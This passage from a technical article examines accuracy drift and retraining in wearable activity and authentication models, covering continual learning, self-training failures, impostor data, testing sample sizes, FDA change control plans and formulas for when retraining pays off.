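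They tested ContAuth on the sound of people's breathing, on EMG from the forearm, and on gait. The gait data came from accelerometers in phones that 14 people carried in a trouser pocket, over at least three sessions with different shoes and clothes. The main measure was how often the system accepted the true user:

| Signal | Unchanged model | ContAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Gait | Falls by 50 percentage points | Falls by 7 points |
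| EMG | Below 40% after one session | At least 70% in every session |
| Breathing | Falls by up to 15–20 points | At least 85% in every session |

Chauhan and colleagues also report that ContAuth's largest improvement on any dataset was 35 points. The two gait models probably started from different levels, since otherwise ContAuth's advantage would have been 43 points. Updating just the LSTM after each session usually helped only marginally, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the online classifier.

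ContAuth could also add new users without training from scratch. It used iCaRL, a replay method, and stored between 1% and 40% of the training data. The best amount ranged from 5% for deep breathing to 40% for gait and EMG, and took up 10 to 94 MB. Storing more did not always improve results. Training only the last layer for each new user worked very badly, with F1 scores of 0.26 to 0.61 on the breathing data, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for ContAuth. Last-layer training worked much better for Rahimi Azghan and colleagues, whose network always chose among the same activities. In ContAuth, each new user is a new label, and training on that user's data alone does nothing to preserve the last layer's ability to recognise the others.

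The researchers measured update times on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer they compare to high-end phones of the time:

| Update | Time |
|---|---|
| Online classifier, one window | About 0.005 seconds |
| LSTM, after a session, with the graphics processor | 25 seconds to 5 minutes |
| LSTM, after a session, without it | 4 to 17 minutes, or 70 minutes for EMG |

An online classifier takes up less than 25 KB, so it could plausibly run on a watch. A phone would be better for updating the LSTM, perhaps overnight while it charges.

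### When a model labels its own training data

Most wearers will label only a few windows, so some systems use the model's own predictions as labels, a method called self-training. Self-training can work when most of the predictions are right. In the example where both averages fall by 0.05 g, the old threshold still labels 84% of running correctly. Moving the threshold to the midpoint between the average readings of the two self-labelled groups puts it at about 0.37 g and reduces the error from 8.0% to 2.8%.

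The same procedure fails if the wearer's movements haven't changed but they only walk for several weeks. The model initially mistakes 2.3% of walking for running. It treats these windows as true examples of running, although they are just the most vigorous walking, and moves the threshold towards them. Each update then produces more wrong labels for the next:

| Updates completed | Threshold | Walking labelled as running |
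|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 g | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.36 g | 12% |
| 2 | 0.34 g | 24% |
| 3 | 0.32 g | 33% |

Self-training has also made classifiers worse on real recordings. On EMG data collected over a day, Huang and colleagues compared a frozen classifier, one that learned from its own labels (ordinary self-training), and their method of replacing nearby examples. Their method was 9.0 percentage points better than the frozen classifier and 13.4 points better than ordinary self-training, so ordinary self-training was about four points worse than the frozen classifier.

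Siirtola and Röning (2023), in *Feature Relevance Analysis to Explain Concept Drift*, studied which wrong labels do the most damage. They used recordings of ten people doing seven activities with a phone on the arm, and deliberately mislabelled some of the training data. Random errors spread across all the activities had little effect. But when they labelled 10% of the walking-upstairs windows "downstairs", the new model recognised walking upstairs only about half the time.

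Random labeling errors do less harm than systematic ones because they are spread across different labels, so the correct label usually remains the most common one for a given signal. A model's own mistakes tend to be systematic. If it confuses going upstairs with going downstairs, the next model trained on its labels will learn the same confusion.

Siirtola and Röning call the resulting decline "concept drift", although the wearer's signals and activities may not have changed at all. Their method identifies the cause by measuring how much each model relies on each of 20 features:

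1. They train a clean model on almost entirely correct labels.
2. For each likely cause of error, they train a model on the worst case, for example with every window of cycling labelled as walking.
3. For each feature, they calculate (clean relevance − new relevance) / clean relevance. A positive result means the new model relies on the feature less.
4. They look for groups of features whose total identifies a single cause.

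The table shows the totals for the three causes they tested, calculated from the published values.

| Features | Random labels | Cycling labelled as walking | Upstairs labelled as downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | +16.0 | −9.8 | −4.2 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | +2.0 | −5.4 | +1.3 |
| 12, 17 and 20 | +2.6 | +0.7 | −0.6 |

If only the total for features 2, 4 and 6 turns negative while the total for 12, 17 and 20 stays positive, the model has probably confused cycling with walking. The watch can then prompt the wearer to check just those two activities. Siirtola and Röning chose the feature groups by hand from a small dataset and acknowledge that they couldn't study how natural variation affects them. The method also recognises only causes that the developer anticipated.

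A simpler safeguard is to ask the wearer about windows that the model labels with low confidence. In the researchers' earlier work, wearers had to label about 10% of the windows. Asking the wearer reduces wrong labels but misses mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. With five-second windows, 10% is also 72 questions an hour, unless the watch can combine them.

New activities make self-training harder, because the model has no correct label to give them. Schiemer, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Online continual learning for human activity recognition*, using unlabelled streams that mixed known and new activities. Existing continual learning methods performed poorly. The researchers' method, OCL-HAR, improved the F1 score by up to 0.17 with all windows pooled and by up to 0.23 with each activity weighted equally.

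### When the new data comes from an impostor

A system that recognizes a device's owner by their walk should learn only from the owner's data, but a thief's walk and a change in the owner's walk can both lower the confidence score. If the system mislabels some of the thief's data as the owner's and retrains on it, the new model becomes more likely to accept the thief.

SmarterYou retrains only after the score has stayed low but positive for a sustained period, which a thief is unlikely to achieve. Lee and Lee had participants watch a video of a phone's owner and imitate the owner's behavior. SmarterYou locked out 90% of the imitators within six seconds and all of them within 18. Lee and Lee calculate that if the system wrongly accepts 2.8% of windows from other people, the chance of another person passing three checks in a row is 0.028³, or about 0.002%. This assumes the checks are independent,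 but someone who naturally moves like the owner could pass many in a row.

A classifier that updates after every window has no such waiting period. On gait data, Chauhan and colleagues' system, ContAuth, wrongly accepted attackers 11% of the time. If a system like this uses its own decisions as labels, every accepted window from an attacker becomes training data for the owner's profile. The study included gait attacks only in the first test session, so its results don't show whether continued updating makes the system easier to fool.

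One defence is to learn only from data recorded soon after the owner enters a password or uses a fingerprint. Lee and Lee also recommend a second form of authentication, which helps the owner too. If a knee injury changes the owner's walk so much that the score turns negative, SmarterYou will lock them out, and it can't safely learn the new walk until they prove their identity in another way.

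## What retraining costs in long-term wearable use

Retraining a wearable model takes new labels, computing power and testing. A change to a medical device may also need a regulator's approval. Any update can make a patient's new readings hard to compare with earlier ones. How often retraining is worthwhile depends on how these drawbacks compare with the harm from lost accuracy.

### Labels

The cost of labels depends on where they come from. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 labelled five-second windows from one wearer:

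| Source | Effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five questions a day on the watch | 200 days | The first answers may be out of date by the end |
| Six-minute walking tests at a clinic | 14 visits | The labels cover only walking |
| An observer who follows the wearer | 83 minutes | Neighbouring windows are closely related |

If each answer takes ten seconds, the wearer spends almost three hours on the questions. A company can collect labels for a shared model much faster. If 1,000 wearers answer one question each, it has 1,000 labels in a day, from many people and situations. But one labeled window per person is far too little to adapt the model to any individual wearer.

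Observation is expensive because it takes a lot of staff time. At $30 an hour, the 34 hours of observation in the earlier study of sitting would cost about $1,000.

### Computing power, memory and battery

Pavan and colleagues surveyed about 70 works on learning on very small devices, whose processors use less than 500 milliwatts and have RAM on the order of a megabyte. They identify peak RAM use as the main limit. A frozen network can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Training works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change, so it must keep those results, along with the parameters and the stored examples.

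Memory use also depends on how many parameters change. Training all 21.4 million parameters of TransfHAR's network, at 32 bits each, would take at least 171 MB, half for the parameters and half for the calculated changes. Training only the 385 parameters for one added activity takes about 3 KB.

An hour of training at 500 milliwatts uses 0.5 watt-hours, or about 40% of a 1.2 watt-hour watch battery. ContAuth's larger network took 4 to 70 minutes per update on a computer much more powerful than a watch, without a graphics processor. A watch can do occasional training while it charges, so battery life matters most for systems that update throughout the day.

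Training in the cloud avoids these limits but requires the watch to send data. An accelerometer that records three axes at 50 Hz, with two bytes per reading, produces 26 MB a day. A million such watches would produce about 181 TB a week. A set of 1,000 labelled windows takes up only 1.5 MB, so a company can avoid most of this transfer by uploading only those windows.

Uploaded signals also reveal how people move, which can be enough to identify them. In federated learning, each device instead trains on its own data and sends only its updated parameters to a server, which averages them. Veerapaneni and Delhibabu (2026), in *Trustworthy intelligent rooms*, propose this for hospital monitoring but warn that a compromised participant could send harmful updates, for instance to make the model miss falls in certain patients. Federated learning also doesn't always reduce data transfer. At 16 bits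 each, 21.4 million parameters take up 43 MB, which is more than a day's raw accelerometer data, and training usually takes several rounds of updates.

### Testing the new version

To measure the new version's accuracy, a developer needs approximately this many labelled test windows:

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected accuracy, *d* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of two percentage points, *n* = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864.

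| Expected accuracy | Margin | Independent windows |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±5 points | 138 |
| 90% | ±2 points | 864 |
| 90% | ±1 point | 3,457 |
| 80% | ±2 points | 1,537 |

The windows must be independent. If correlation makes 19 consecutive windows worth only one independent window, as in the earlier example, the developer needs about 16,400 consecutive windows, or 23 hours of labelled recording. Rare activities take longer to test. Collecting 864 windows of cycling, for example, would take about 200 hours of everyday recording even if the windows were independent.

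Showing that the new version is better than the old one is a separate problem. Suppose the old version is 88% accurate and the new one 90%. If the developer tests each on a different set of 864 windows, the margin of error on the difference is 2.9 points, too wide to confirm a two-point improvement. Testing both on the same 864 windows narrows the margin because both versions are right or both are wrong on most windows. If the new version alone is right on 4% of windows and the old version alone is right on 2%, the margin falls to 1.6 points.

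Reusing the same test data makes results look too good. If a developer tries 20 versions that are all truly 90% accurate and make independent errors, the best will score about 92% on 864 windows by luck. Each update therefore needs either fresh test data or strict limits on how often developers can use the old set.

Testing is hardest when every watch trains its own model. Pavan and colleagues point out that developers can't validate such models before they are used in the field. A watch could store 864 labelled windows in 1.3 MB and reject any update that performs badly on them. This check would catch a badly damaged model, but the windows come from other people, so it can't determine whether the update suits this wearer.

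### Regulatory approval

Software that helps to diagnose or treat a disease is usually a medical device, while a fitness app that only counts steps usually isn't. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has authorised certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make them without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

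The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
3. an assessment of their impact

The FDA's December 2024 edition gives examples of what a plan does and doesn't cover. In one, a manufacturer retrains software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to release a retrained version with fewer false alarms if it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan didn't include it.

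In another example, a manufacturer follows its plan to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer). That change also requires a new submission. The same could apply to a gait monitor if its manufacturer replaces clinic observers' labels with labels from a phone. Because labels are scarce after release, before writing the plan a wearable manufacturer should choose a source of labels that it can maintain for years.

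A predetermined change control plan moves some of the cost of retraining to the start. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in August 2026. The document warns that preparing a plan raises initial costs and can delay a product's launch. It suggests that manufacturers worried about delay submit the plan with their first change instead of with the original product. Revising a plan will usually require another authorisation.

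Acceptance also varies between countries. IMDRF notes that some regulators may not accept such plans at all, and that some may not allow changes for a single hospital or patient. A watch that adapts to its owner makes this kind of change, so a manufacturer may be able to sell it in one country but need a shared model in another.

### Comparing readings before and after an update

Replacing a model with a more accurate version can make a patient appear to have changed. Suppose a patient walks for 60 minutes a day both before and after the update. If the old version detects 80% of that walking and the new one detects 90%, the recorded total rises from 48 to 54 minutes, and a doctor could mistake the 12.5% increase for recovery.

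One solution is to run the new version of the model on the old signals. The FDA's 2024 edition asks manufacturers whether they will do this where possible, and whether they plan to tell patients about clinically important differences. Rerunning the model requires the manufacturer to have kept the raw signals, which take up about 9.5 GB per patient per year for an accelerometer sampling at 50 Hz.

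Rerunning old data through a new model version works well if that version is better for every period, for example because its training data includes more people. But after real drift, rerunning can make the record less accurate. In the earlier example of walking and running, the threshold that suits the wearer's gentler arm swing is wrong for recordings from before the change, so the most accurate record uses each threshold for its own period.

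If the old signals no longer exist, the company can run both versions of the model side by side for a few weeks and calculate the ratio between their walking totals for each patient. That ratio, such as 54 to 48, would then convert the patient's old totals to the new scale. It may become inaccurate if the patient's gait changes, because the two versions may differ more for a slow or uneven walk.

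Clinical trials can keep one model version until the end, but the readings may still not be comparable over time. After a wearer's arm swing changes, the old threshold misses more of their running, so they appear to run less.

### A simple rule for how often to retrain

Suppose accuracy falls by *r* percentage points a week after each update, each lost point costs *c* dollars a week, and an update costs *K* dollars and restores the original accuracy. After *t* weeks, the loss is *rt* points. Over *T* weeks the average loss is *rT*/2, so the average weekly cost, including the update, is:

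*K*/*T* + *crT*/2

Frequent updates make the first term large, and infrequent updates make the second term large. Setting the derivative, −*K*/*T*² + *cr*/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T* = √(2*K*/(*cr*))

With *K* = $1,000, *c* = $40 and *r* = 0.5, the best interval is √(2,000/20), or 10 weeks.

| Interval | Updates, per week | Lost accuracy, per week | Total, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
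| 5 weeks | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 10 weeks | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 20 weeks | $50 | $200 | $250 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%, so rough estimates of the costs are good enough. The best interval also grows only with the square root of the cost of an update. If the need for a new regulatory submission raised that cost a hundredfold, to $100,000, the best interval would be ten times as long, or 100 weeks.

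The retraining interval can't be shorter than the time it takes to collect the labels. At five answers a day, one wearer needs 25 weeks to provide 864 labels for testing alone. A ten-week schedule is therefore realistic only if the company combines labels from several wearers or accepts a less precise test.

### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule is based on accuracy falling steadily. If a replacement watch suddenly lowers accuracy by 12 points just after an update, waiting ten weeks for the next update costs $480 a week, or $4,800 in total. Retraining immediately would pay for itself in about two weeks. A schedule therefore also needs a trigger for retraining after sudden drift.

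The opposite mistake is to retrain too often when the error levels off. In the seven-day study of leg muscle signals and motion described earlier, the frozen model's error rose by 3.5 points overnight and then hardly changed. A developer who treated this as a steady rise of 3.5 points a day would calculate a retraining interval of ten days. One update with data from several sensor fittings might be enough.

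If the loss rises toward a maximum of *A* points, closing about 63% of the remaining gap every *τ* weeks, and each point of loss costs *c* per week, an update can save at most *c* · *A* · *τ* compared with leaving the model at its maximum loss. With *A* = 4, *τ* = 2 and *c* = $40, that limit is $320, so a $1,000 update is never worthwhile.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. An average loss of 0.5 points a week could mean that every wearer loses 0.5 points, or that one in ten loses 5 points and the rest lose nothing. The rule sets ten weeks between updates in both cases, but in the second case the affected wearers would lose 50 points in that time. Their gait might be changing because of an illness, which is when a medical device matters most. A company can set a maximum loss for any group of wearers and update sooner when a group reaches it.

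### Methods that weigh costs against accuracy

Recent methods replace some of the rule's assumptions with data. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (November 2026) assigns separate costs to retraining, raising an alert and returning to an earlier version. This suits wearables, where the cost of an alert might be close to zero and returning to the old version could quickly undo a faulty update. According to the paper, other recent methods decide only when to retrain. One of them, RCCDA (2025), sets thresholds for updating a model within a limited budget.

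*When to Retrain* limits the number of updates instead of penalizing each one. After a sudden change, the policy that retrained whenever errors exceeded a threshold was 49.3% accurate with fast updates and 71.7% accurate with slow ones. It did better with slow updates because the delay kept it from using all its updates on false alarms before the change. A minimum gap between updates might do the same without making each update slow.

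Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, minimise the combined cost of updates and errors, as the simple rule does, but they don't assume a steady loss:

1. They measure how accurate earlier versions of the model were on data from later periods.
2. They fit a simple regression that predicts a version's error from its training date, the test date, the gap between them and measures of how the data has changed.
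3. They forecast the errors of the current model and possible new ones, and take the uncertainty of the forecasts into account when deciding whether to retrain.

The method outperformed existing ones on seven datasets. It is designed for companies with only 10 to 20 past versions and datasets. A new watch has none, so its manufacturer would have to start with something like the simple rule.

Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many updates can be worthwhile over *H* periods:

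number of updates ≤ *H* − √(*α*/*L*)

Here *α* is the cost of an update divided by the cost of being wrong on every prediction for one period, and *L* is the largest difference in error between models trained one period apart. In the example above, being wrong on every prediction would cost $4,000 a week, so *α* is 0.25. *L* is 0.005, and the square root is about 7.1 weeks. If the product has only eight weeks left, the limit is below one and retraining can't save money. Over a year, the limit is 44 updates while the simple rule suggests about five, so the limit is useful mainly for products near the end of their life.

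Older methods address parts of the same problem. The periodic version of CARA, in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), uses past data instead of a formula to find the best fixed retraining interval. Regol and colleagues object that CARA needs a lot of computation and assumes the data hardly changes.

*Retraining and Dynamic Privilege for Implicit Authentication Systems* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2015) proposed a retraining schedule that differs for each phone owner. The system compares recent behaviour with the training data and retrains when the variation in the differences exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold keeps the model more accurate but uses more energy. The developer still has to choose the threshold, and so has to decide how much energy a gain in accuracy is worth.

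### The case for not retraining

Some losses of accuracy take less effort to fix than retraining requires. Fixes include recalibrating the sensor against gravity and asking the wearer to put a turned watch back in place, as REFIT does when its own correction fails. Retraining on data from the turned watch could even do harm, because the new model may fail once the wearer straightens the watch.

A system can also limit what it does when it is uncertain. *Dynamic Multi-level Privilege Control in Behavior-based Implicit Authentication Systems Leveraging Mobile Devices* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a phone lock that avoids frequent retraining this way. If the owner's behaviour becomes unusual, the phone blocks sensitive apps such as banking but leaves less sensitive ones available until the owner enters a PIN. In tests on data from 130 people, this improved accuracy by 18.63%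 and reduced the average delay in authentication by about seven minutes. A health watch could similarly mark an hour as uncertain instead of guessing the activity.

Retraining also makes little sense if only the signals have changed. While choosing data for *When to Retrain*, Dasari found that 190 of 428 features had changed significantly in a set of 590,000 payments, but models had not consistently become less accurate. Retraining can lower accuracy if the new data is too limited. On loan records, a model that was updated after every example averaged 71.5% accuracy without full retraining and 70.2% with scheduled retraining, which discarded some of what it had learned.

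Finally, a company can accept the loss if the device has little time left in use and the model's errors don't put the wearer at risk. One update halfway through the remaining *H* weeks costs *K* and saves *crH*²/4, so it pays only if *H* is greater than 2√(*K*/(*cr*)), which is about 14 weeks with the costs above.
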